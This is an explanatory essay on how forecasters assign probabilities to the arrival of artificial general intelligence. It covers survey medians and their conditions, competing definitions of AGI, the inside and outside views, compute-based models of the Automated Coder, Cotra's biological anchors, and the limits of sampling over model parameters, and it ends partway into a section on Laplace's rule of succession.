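# How Forecasters Put Probabilities on AGI, and How They Allow for Their Own Models Being Wrong

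## What does it mean to give AGI a probability by a certain year?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI about as capable as skilled humans across most cognitive work. Nobody can calculate the date on which it will appear, so forecasters give probabilities instead: 50% by 2030, say, or 10% by 2028. They get these numbers from mathematical models of AI progress, from the record of earlier technologies, from surveys of experts and from one another, and people in the field call the results "timelines". The numbers have moved a good deal. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American policy institute RAND, describe a shift over five years from mid-century towards the near term, with prediction markets and models based on computing power now centred on the 2030s. (Large language models drafted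 most of that review; the researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

A probability of AGI by a certain year is a credence, a degree of belief written as a number between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 50% in AGI by 2030 would find either side of an even-money bet on it equally attractive. Weather forecasters can check their credences against the record, and they are well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they gave a 30% chance of rain. AGI will arrive once or not at all, so its forecasters can't be checked this way. If 2030 passes without AGI, someone who said 50% loses some credibility, though less than someone who said 95%, and neither forecast is refuted. Evidence of calibration has to come from other questions. Sarma and colleagues point out that the forecasting site Metaculus has a strong record on questions that have closed, but they doubt that skill on short,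 well-specified questions carries over to an event without precedent.

### Reading the curve

A complete forecast gives the probability that AGI will have arrived by each year, and these probabilities form a cumulative curve. The curve never falls, because if AGI has arrived by 2030, it has also arrived by 2035. The forecaster thinks arrival is especially likely in the years when the curve climbs steeply. Few people can draw such a curve from scratch, so surveyors usually ask for a few points on it. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) re-examines a large survey of AI researchers in which each respondent gave three pairs of year and probability for a milestone. Analysts then fitted a continuous curve to each person's answers and combined the curves, and both steps required judgement.

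People often summarize the curve as a single year, usually its mode, median or mean. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the year by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. The mean is the average of all possible years, weighted by their probabilities. The three coincide when a forecast is symmetrical. They can differ for AGI forecasts, which are lopsided because AGI cannot arrive earlier than now but could arrive much later.

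Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has published his probability distribution for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, known as Top-Expert-Dominating AI or TED-AI. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses it in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. The mode, or most likely year, is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that TED-AI exists by then. The median is 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest tenth and the latest tenth of the probability, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord does not give a mean, but it must be later than the median. The half of the probability before 2030 lies at most four years before it, so it can pull the mean back by at most two years. The tenth beyond 2050 pushes the mean forward by more than two years on its own, and the 40% in between pushes it further.

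The curve also changes as time passes, even if the forecaster learns only that the milestone hasn't arrived. Ord reads Kokotajlo's curve as giving a 28% chance that the milestone falls in the current American presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. If TED-AI hasn't arrived by January 2029, the first 28 points drop out and the remaining 72 are scaled up to 100, so the next term's chance rises to 35/72, or 49%. Kokotajlo's median would then be early 2033, three years later than before, even though he hadn't changed his mind about anything. In practice he would have learned a great deal by 2029, which could move the median either way.

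### Whether and when

AGI may never come, so the probabilities for all years may add up to less than 100%. People may overlook that possibility if a survey asks only "in what year?" The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), split the question in two. LEAP collects monthly forecasts from experts in industry, academia and policy, as well as from superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of experts at 339.

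*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the LEAP panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%. Panelists then estimated when this would happen, assuming it does, and the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

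Those three percentages assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which is itself given an 80% chance. Multiplying each percentage by 0.8 gives the overall chance of AGI by that year.

| By the end of | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The Institute's headline gives a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050" but omits the condition, so a reader could easily take it as an even chance by 2050. The panel's answers imply a 40% chance. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 50/80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them gives 2057 or 2058. The overall median is probably a little earlier, because the panel puts less probability on later decades, but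 it is still in the late 2050s, about seven years after the year in the headline. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, which implies a 40% chance by 2047. Neither forecast has a mean, because 20% of the probability has no year attached.

Even 40% is approximate, because it is the product of two medians, and the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of AGI this century at 40%, 80% and 90%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes this century, at 50%, 20% and 60%. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But the three forecasters' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 20%, 16% and 54%, with a median of 20%. Multiplying the medians gives the exact answer when the forecasters rank in the same order on both questions. That may be roughly true of the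 LEAP panel, but checking it would require the individual answers.

A median also conceals how far apart the panelists are. In an earlier LEAP question about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040, Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter gave only 30%. (In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, and said that one of its internal models had generated the proof.)

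### What the number is about

The Wave 8 question defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. This standard is demanding because a system that fell short in a single occupation, or cost too much, would not qualify. In a footnote to the same post, the Institute instead describes the target as AI that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best human is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" of tasks is looser than a requirement covering every occupation, so anyone who quotes the 2050 figure has reason to say which definition it refers to.

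Other forecasters use different targets. OpenAI's charter refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". Some use "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland also forecast an Automated Coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as AI for which the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Median forecasts for different targets can be decades apart. In the main survey of AI researchers, according to Sarma and colleagues, the median respondent gave 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the "full automation of labor". The two targets are so similar that 69 years of real events are unlikely to separate them, so much of the gap must come from how people react to the wording.

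Some of the disagreement, though, arises because forecasters are dating different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in ordinary products and workflows, and when it measurably changes the economy or geopolitics. Electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, so the lags seen with earlier technologies may not hold for AI. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

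Someone also has to decide whether the event has happened. Metaculus writes down criteria that a moderator can check. Such criteria tend to be narrower and easier to meet than the broad idea of AGI, so Sarma and colleagues suspect that platforms like Metaculus produce earlier dates for that reason alone. Wave 8 relies on the majority opinion of its panel, so a panelist who expects AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2050. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* identifies a related error in a different LEAP question. The Institute asked what percentage of panelists would, in 2030, describe AI progress as "rapid", then reported the answers as though they were the probability of rapid progress. Someone quite sure that progress will be moderate may still expect 20% of the panel to call it rapid, and should then answer 20%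 even though their own probability of rapid progress is close to zero.

Many forecasts are also conditional on the world carrying on much as it is. Sarma and colleagues say that their analysis largely assumes this, and they list what could break the assumption: a technical plateau, shortages of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash, or regulation. A common condition is that there is no deliberate slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by 2035 on that condition, thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown, and gives AGI a 20% chance by 2035 if one happens. The unconditional forecast is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. A government considering a slowdown needs the 60% figure to judge what happens if it does nothing, while someone planning a career needs the 50% figure.

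### Has it already happened?

Some definitions of AGI leave nothing to forecast, because their proponents think AI already meets them. In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that current large language models already have general intelligence. In Johnson's summary for the University of California, they reason that a machine need not know everything or master every field, since no human does. They rank the evidence in three tiers: ordinary literacy and conversation; expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary discoveries. They say that the best models have passed the first two tiers and that very few humans reach the third.

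Philosophers who commented on the piece under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* were mostly unpersuaded. Tim Maudlin objected that a big enough look-up table could in principle give the right typed answer to anything without being at all intelligent, so good answers cannot be the criterion for intelligence. His objection matters much less for most forecasts than for the question of what intelligence is, since a look-up table that outperformed professionals in every desk job at five times their wages would meet the Wave 8 definition. Daniel Story's complaint is a bigger problem for forecasters. He noted that the piece starts from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, then treats the demand that it handle tasks involving a body as human bias, which changes what counts as AGI.

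Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026) argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, which test scores do not establish. They cite a comparison in which language models often matched human judgments of how reliable news sources were, but judged confidently when the evidence was thin or conflicting and the humans held back. Their economic evidence is weaker because it relies partly on 2023 estimates of how few workplace tasks AI could do reliably, and those estimates predate the models in dispute.

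The argument resumed when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither gave a definition or a test. Huang had made a similar claim months earlier, and R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) reports that his working definition then was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to call Astra AGI, although the model had scored close to the maximum in one configuration on the foundation's puzzle-like test, ARC-AGI-3. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh is confident that people will find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. The article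 also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes that AI passed the threshold several years ago by some older definitions. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that his company had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

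Ord compares AGI to a cloud partway up a mountain, with superintelligence as the clear air above it. Hikers in the valley benefit from talking about being inside the cloud, because it leads them to pack ropes. The idea is far less useful at the cloud's edge, where the haze thickens so gradually that nobody can say when they entered. Ord thinks it is already getting misty. He suggests forecasting consequences instead, such as AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were bad, or AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress.

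Two people can therefore give very different probabilities for AGI even if they agree about what machines can and will do. By the standard in the *Nature* comment, the probability that AGI has arrived is 100%. Two months after the comment appeared, the median expert in Wave 8 gave AGI, by that survey's standard, about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. Vagueness about the threshold also matters more in a short forecast than in a long one. A five-year disagreement over when the threshold is crossed makes little difference to a median in the late 2050s, but a very large one to a median of 2028.

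### The inside view and the outside view

Two forecasters who agree on the definition, the judge and the conditions can still be far apart, because they start from different kinds of evidence. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called these starting points the inside view and the outside view. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman traces the distinction to a textbook that took longer than its writers expected. In the 1970s he put together a team in Israel to write a school curriculum on judgement and decision making. After about a year of Friday meetings, they had an outline and a couple of chapters. He asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years, and none was above two and a half.

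Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox realised that about 40% of them had never finished, and the others he could think of had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own guess of about two years. The team carried on anyway, and the book took eight years and was never used.

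The team had taken the inside view, an estimate built from the particulars of the case, such as the chapters written so far, the chapters left and a margin for error. Kahneman's question to Fox drew out the outside view, an estimate built from how a class of similar cases, called the reference class, turned out. The outside view included a probability of failure, which no one in the room had considered. Like the LEAP question, it had two parts, a 60% chance of finishing at all and a time of seven to ten years if they did. Together these put the chance of a finished book within two years close to zero, and the overall chance of finishing would not have reached 50% for at least nine years.

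The story is an illustration and only weak evidence, and Kahneman himself calls the outside view's accuracy in this instance a fluke. The details also vary between tellings. An earlier version, which he published with the management scholar Dan Lovallo and which *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* quotes, puts the chance of failure at 50% instead of 40%. In a talk, *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*, Kahneman (2007) admitted that after so many tellings he could not be sure whether he remembered the event or the story. His general argument does not depend on the details. Plans fail in many ways, each too unlikely to foresee, and the record of similar cases already includes all of them. He therefore recommends starting from the record and adjusting for what is special about the case. He also warns that choosing the reference class is often difficult. It was easy for the curriculum because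 other teams had written curricula, but no one has built AGI, at least by the definitions most forecasters use.

An explicit model of AI progress, with equations for things like the growth of computing power, is a detailed inside view. The probability it produces is the model output. Forecasters seldom believe exactly that number, because the model may be wrong and leaves things out. Their all-things-considered forecast is the number they settle on after allowing for model error, the outside view and other people's opinions. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. Their model is based on measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, but one of the reasons they gave in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) was that some company researchers they respect kept predicting automated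 AI research even sooner than they did. They gave this only a little weight, since many other researchers expect it later.

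## How does a model of AI progress produce a date?

A model of AI progress starts with estimates of a few present-day quantities, applies a rule for how they change, and calculates when they will reach a threshold. One of the smallest such models is in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from the AI Futures Project, the research group that published *AI 2027*. It uses three numbers to estimate when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive.

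### A date from three numbers

The model tracks how much faster AI makes the software engineers at leading AI companies. A speed-up of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so AI's contribution is the speed-up minus 1. The model assumes that this contribution takes a fixed time to double. The forecaster supplies the speed-up today (Kokotajlo's median estimate is 2x), the doubling time (5 months), and the speed-up that AC would bring (20x).

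AI's contribution is therefore 1 today and 19 when AC arrives. Getting from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, that is about 21 months, which runs from mid-August 2026 to May 2028. The general formula is:

months to AC = doubling time × log₂[(speed-up at AC − 1) ÷ (speed-up today − 1)]

Estimates of today's speed-up vary widely. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found a speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x in a study of developers, but thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff gave estimates with a geometric mean of 4x. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole, which suggests a higher number for coding alone. Kokotajlo chose 2x and treats 1.04x as roughly the lowest plausible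 value.

The doubling time comes mostly from Anthropic's surveys, in which the reported speed-up rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. AI's contribution, which is the speed-up minus 1, therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Mythos Preview, a model well above the company's usual trend. He then raised it to 5 months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who think the doubling is slower. The surveys are weak evidence for any of these figures because the earlier one is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the later one is a different kind of average. Staff may also overrate their own speed-up, but that would distort the doubling time only if the exaggeration changed over time.

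The 20x threshold is a judgement, a little below the 32x that the group's larger model gives in its median case. Changing one input at a time shows how much each affects the result.

| Speed-up today | Doubling time | Speed-up at AC | Doublings needed | Wait | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 4.25 | 15 months | Nov 2027 |
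| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 8.9 | 44 months | Apr 2030 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 2.7 | 13 months | Sep 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 4.95 | 25 months | Sep 2028 |

The wait is proportional to the doubling time but depends only on the logarithms of the threshold and today's speed-up, so errors in those two inputs change the date less. Raising the threshold from 20x to 32x adds less than four months. Today's speed-up matters more because estimates of it vary so widely. Starting from a contribution of 0.04 instead of 1, a 25-fold difference, adds nearly two years.

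The 1.04x row also combines evidence that does not fit together. Someone who thinks engineers gain only 4% must believe that Anthropic's staff are badly wrong about their own speed-up, and so has little reason to accept a doubling time that comes largely from the same staff.

### From one date to a curve

A forecaster who is unsure of the inputs can assign probabilities to several values of each. Suppose, for illustration, that the doubling time has a 50% chance of being 5 months and a 25% chance each of being 3.5 or 10 months. Suppose also that today's speed-up has a 50% chance of being 2x and a 25% chance each of being 1.2x or 4x. With the threshold fixed at 20x, there are nine combinations.

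| | 4x today (25%) | 2x today (50%) | 1.2x today (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling in 3.5 months (25%) | May 2027 | Nov 2027 | Jul 2028 |
| Doubling in 5 months (50%) | Sep 2027 | May 2028 | May 2029 |
| Doubling in 10 months (25%) | Nov 2028 | Mar 2030 | Feb 2032 |

The probability of each date is the product of its row and column probabilities, so May 2028 gets 25% and each corner gets about 6%. Adding these up in order of date gives a cumulative probability of 31% by the end of 2027, 69% by the end of 2028, 81% by the end of 2029 and 94% by the end of 2030. The median is still May 2028, but the slow cases move the mean to October 2028.

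Real forecasts use continuous ranges and more inputs, so a computer does the sampling. It draws a value for each input, runs the model and records the date, then repeats this thousands of times. The probability of AC by 2030 is the share of runs in which AC arrived by then. This method is called Monte Carlo simulation, and its results are only as reliable as the input ranges.

The forecast also depends on whether the inputs are correlated. The table treats them as independent. If a low speed-up today always came with slow doubling, and a high one with fast doubling, only three of the nine combinations would be possible. The median would stay at May 2028, but the chance of waiting until 2032 would rise from 6% to 25%. In its larger model, the AI Futures Project specifies correlations between some of the inputs.

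### What the larger model adds

The three-parameter model only extends a trend, while the AI Futures Project's larger *AI Futures Model* (2025) is an attempt to represent the trend's causes. Its central quantity is effective compute, the amount of computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company doubles its computing power and finds algorithms that need half as much computation for the same result, its effective compute quadruples.

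An increase in effective compute makes AI more capable, so AI can take over more coding tasks. Engineers then get more done, researchers can run experiments faster, and the experiments lead to more efficient software, which raises effective compute again. The loop slows because experiments need computing power as well as code and because new ideas become harder to find. Slower growth in chips and staff may slow it further. Since August 2026 the model has also allowed for the time it takes to train a new AI before anyone can benefit from a better algorithm.

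After AC, the model tracks what the group calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. An AI that matches the best human researcher in taste and can do all the coding is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). How quickly AI then reaches superintelligence depends largely on whether its taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The model can therefore give dates for several milestones, although the group trusts it less for the later ones.

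Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) describes a simpler version of the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. It also shows why AI's contribution might double steadily. Let *f* be the share of research tasks that AI can do. Kwa assumes that AI does its share so quickly that people's remaining work sets the pace, so research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). Automating half the tasks gives a 2x speed-up, and automating 95% gives 20x. AI's contribution, defined as the speed-up minus 1, is then *f*/(1 − *f*).

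Kwa also assumes that *f* follows a logistic curve, rising in an S-shape from near 0 to near 1 as effective compute grows. On this curve, *f*/(1 − *f*) rises by the same factor whenever effective compute rises by a given factor. If effective compute grows exponentially, *f*/(1 − *f*) therefore does too. Kwa assumes that effective compute is growing about 13-fold a year in early 2026, with hardware growing 2.6-fold and software efficiency 5-fold. Combined with his range for how readily capability turns into automation, this implies that *f*/(1 − *f*) doubles every 5 to 14 months. Kokotajlo's 5 months is at the fast end, though his figure is for coding and Kwa's covers all AI research.

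In Kwa's median result, AI automates 99% of AI research in late 2032. He chose assumptions that would tend to delay the date. He describes his inputs as educated guesses, and turning them into a model and a write-up took about 15 hours. The date is most sensitive to two of these inputs: how quickly software improvements get harder to find, and how much more capable AI must become to automate the next portion of the work.

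The two models also differ on whether AI ever reaches full automation. Kwa's curve approaches 100% without reaching it, so he dates 99%. The AI Futures Project's curve for coding levels off at 105%, so it crosses 100% at a definite level of capability. Kwa finds the 105% somewhat arbitrary, but the model needs something like it to give a date for full automation. A reader commenting on the post raised a related objection to the three-parameter version, that however much AI speeds up engineers, this does not show it could work without any. A company would see a 20x speed-up if AI did 95% of the tasks instantly and humans were still indispensable for the rest.

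### Where to put the Automated Coder

The larger model still needs a figure for how much effective compute AC requires. No one can measure that directly, so the AI Futures Project estimates it from three trends.

The original method used time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human would take. METR measures time horizons on coding tasks, and they have grown exponentially. The forecaster extends this trend to the horizon AC would need, but it is unclear how long that is. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough, or whether AC would need a 100-year horizon.

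The shape of the trend is just as uncertain. An AI that beats humans on tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so the group expects the horizon to grow faster than exponentially at some point. Kokotajlo found that switching his model to a plain exponential delayed AC by five years, to 2034. Kwa reports that changing only the parameter that controls this acceleration can move AC from 2028 to 2049.

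Benchmark tasks may also be a poor guide to real ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam used OpenAI's internal data to argue that the time horizon for real research work at 80% success had grown much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied. If he is right, the benchmark trend will reach the time horizon required for AC before AI reaches it on real work.

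The coding speed-up gives a clearer threshold, since a company whose AI speeds up coding 20- or 30-fold is probably close to no longer needing engineers. The speed-up's trend also looks closer to exponential than the time-horizon trend. In the full model, the forecaster sets today's speed-up and its current doubling time, and the equations determine how capable AI must be to replace the engineers. But the speed-up is hard to measure, and estimates range from 1.04x to 4x.

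Revenue is easy to observe but less closely tied to coding. The group fits a curve relating the leading AI developer's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index is rising by about 15 points a year. The forecaster then guesses how much the leading company would be earning when AC arrives. The group expects revenue growth to slow and uses a current rate of 5 to 7 times a year. Revenue also depends on profit margins and the share of computing power a company devotes to customers, so it can rise without any gain in capability.

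Each forecaster gives the three methods weights, which set the share of simulated dates that each method contributes to the final distribution. All three forecasters give the coding speed-up the most weight. In August, their final median dates for AC were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. The medians differ partly because the forecasters chose different inputs and partly because each adjusted the result by hand.

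With Kokotajlo's inputs, the three methods gave much the same date. He took this as some reason for confidence, but the agreement is weak evidence. The group concedes that it may have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed its existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he chose his own figures for the speed-up. The methods also share the same equations for compute growth and research feedback, so a mistake in those would shift all three dates.

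### Biological anchors

Before there were good benchmark trends to extend, forecasters mainly estimated the compute requirement by looking at the human brain. The best-known attempt is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She forecast transformative AI by estimating how much computation it would take to train such a system and when somebody could afford that much. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, says she started by treating the brain as a "proof of concept", on the reasoning that as much computation as went into producing human intelligence should be enough to produce a general intelligence.

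Cotra used six "biological anchors" to estimate that computation. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is the computation all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Three neural network anchors start from the brain's processing power and use measured trends to estimate the computation needed to train a network of that size. They differ in the length of the tasks the AI must learn to plan, from seconds to years. The genome anchor bases the network's size on the amount of information in human DNA. Cotra gave the six a combined weight of 90% and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them greatly underestimate the computation needed.

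She then projected the largest training run that anyone could afford each year, based on the price of computation, the willingness to spend and improvements in algorithms. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is roughly the combined weight she gave to the hypotheses under which that year's largest run would be enough. According to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the probability was 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

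In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. Tom Davidson, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, extended her approach in 2023 to include AI speeding up research, and his median was 2043. Both dates now look late to many forecasters, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces most of the error to one input. Using later data, John Crox found that effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected about 3.6-fold. They were close on spending and chip prices, but they had assumed algorithms would become 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 3 times.

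Alexander estimates that effective compute had to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. By rough arithmetic, that takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress raises growth to about 8.3-fold a year and shortens the wait to 13 years. Cotra's own calculation was more detailed, but it also depends mostly on the growth rate. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, it gave AGI in 2030.

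Cotra had acknowledged this weakness, writing that of the model's four main components, she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition systems, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but cannot tune a system that nobody has built. Later research suggested the opposite, that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks at the frontier, where the easy gains remain, than on old tasks, where researchers have already found them.

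The anchors drew most of the criticism but turned out to matter less. Alexander says the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, so using only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network that plans over hours or days, barely changes the estimate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the approach altogether. His dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* begins with an imaginary version of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010. Yudkowsky objected that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much the brain uses is very little help in predicting when AGI will come. He also expected new methods whose gains would not fit any smooth trend in algorithmic efficiency. Separately, he thought Cotra's dates were too late, because people who found that existing methods would take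 until the 2050s would look for better ones.

The report's defenders answered that it was meant to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. They argued that if the computation used by evolution would be enough, AGI should come no later than the year when someone can afford that much. But the evolution anchor includes only the computation inside brains. Rerunning evolution would also require simulating the animals' environment, which could take far more computation, so the anchor is not a secure upper limit.

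Events have partly supported both sides. Alexander argues that there has been no change of method as radical as the one Yudkowsky had in mind, and that progress has been smooth and measurable, as Cotra assumed. Yudkowsky was still right that her dates were too late. The AI Futures Project thinks brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record, and cites Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. That judgement is generous to Moravec, whose first date passed without AGI and who moved it to 2040. Kurzweil's 2029 and Legg's even odds by 2028 look good because many people now give similar dates, but neither forecast has come true.

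Cotra, who now works at METR, writes in *Planned Obsolescence* (2026) that by early March her January forecast for AI time horizons already seemed clearly too conservative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes her view that Anthropic already appears to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research.

### What sampling cannot reach

Cotra's mistake about algorithmic progress is a case of parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the values that go into a model whose structure is assumed to be right. Forecasters can allow for it by sampling those values from a range. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised the report as overconfident because it used single values for quantities such as algorithmic efficiency. If Cotra had drawn the yearly improvement from a range between 1.3 and 3 times, some runs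 would have produced AGI around 2030, and her curve would have given early dates more weight. But she might have chosen too narrow a range, because the only good evidence she had pointed to 1.7.

David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, identified a different kind of problem. Cotra estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were less efficient than the brain by a factor of about 300, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on comparisons of other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, but even at Cotra's slow rate of improvement, algorithms would become about 190 times as efficient in twenty years. The method therefore could not measure how efficient algorithms were in a particular year, and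 drawing from a wider range around 300 would not have fixed that.

This is model uncertainty, doubt about whether the model's structure is right. The AI Futures Project has since found several structural errors in the model behind *AI 2027*. With median inputs, that model put a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to AC but somewhat more demanding, in January 2027. Its replacement gave December 2031. The group attributes about one of the five years to better parameter values and another to slower projected growth in chips and staff. The remaining three came mostly from changes to the equations. The old model did not account for software improvements getting harder to find, left out the computing power that experiments need, and contained a bug that overstated how much AI was helping in the years before the milestone. Every simulated run contained the same errors, so more runs would have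 made the estimate more precise without correcting it.

Forecasters can turn some structural doubts into parameters, such as the bend in the time-horizon trend and the weights on the three methods for placing AC, but only for alternatives that someone has thought of and written down. Testing the equations against the past would help, but Kwa doubts that he can test his own model this way, because AI automated very little research before 2025 and that automation is the main thing he is modelling. The first tests are only now arriving. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they estimated for November. Such a result might mean that the inputs were too cautious or that an equation was wrong, and forecasters cannot tell which from the result alone.

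Even with correct arithmetic, the table of nine dates leaves out the chance that progress stalls. It gives AC a 100% chance of arriving by February 2032 because, under its rule, AI's contribution keeps doubling until it reaches 19. If the speed-up stalled at 5x, perhaps because people still had to check the AI's work, AC would not arrive on any of the nine dates. Kwa acknowledges the same limit. He thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall" or someone deliberately slows it, and the probability of hitting a wall has to come from outside the model.

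## What can past technologies say about something never built before?

Forecasters can estimate the chance that progress toward AGI stalls partly from the record of earlier projects. Because no one has built AGI, an outside view has to use cases that only partly resemble it, such as other technologies that scientists spent decades pursuing.

The most detailed attempt is Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). A prior is the probability someone starts from before weighing further evidence. Davidson imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field. Each year this person hears how many researchers are working on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether anyone has built AGI yet, but nothing else about what AI can do. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI being built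 by some later year. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise is the same each day but unknown, and that before the first morning every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The same reasoning works for AGI if we count the years in which people have failed to build it instead of the days on which the sun has risen.

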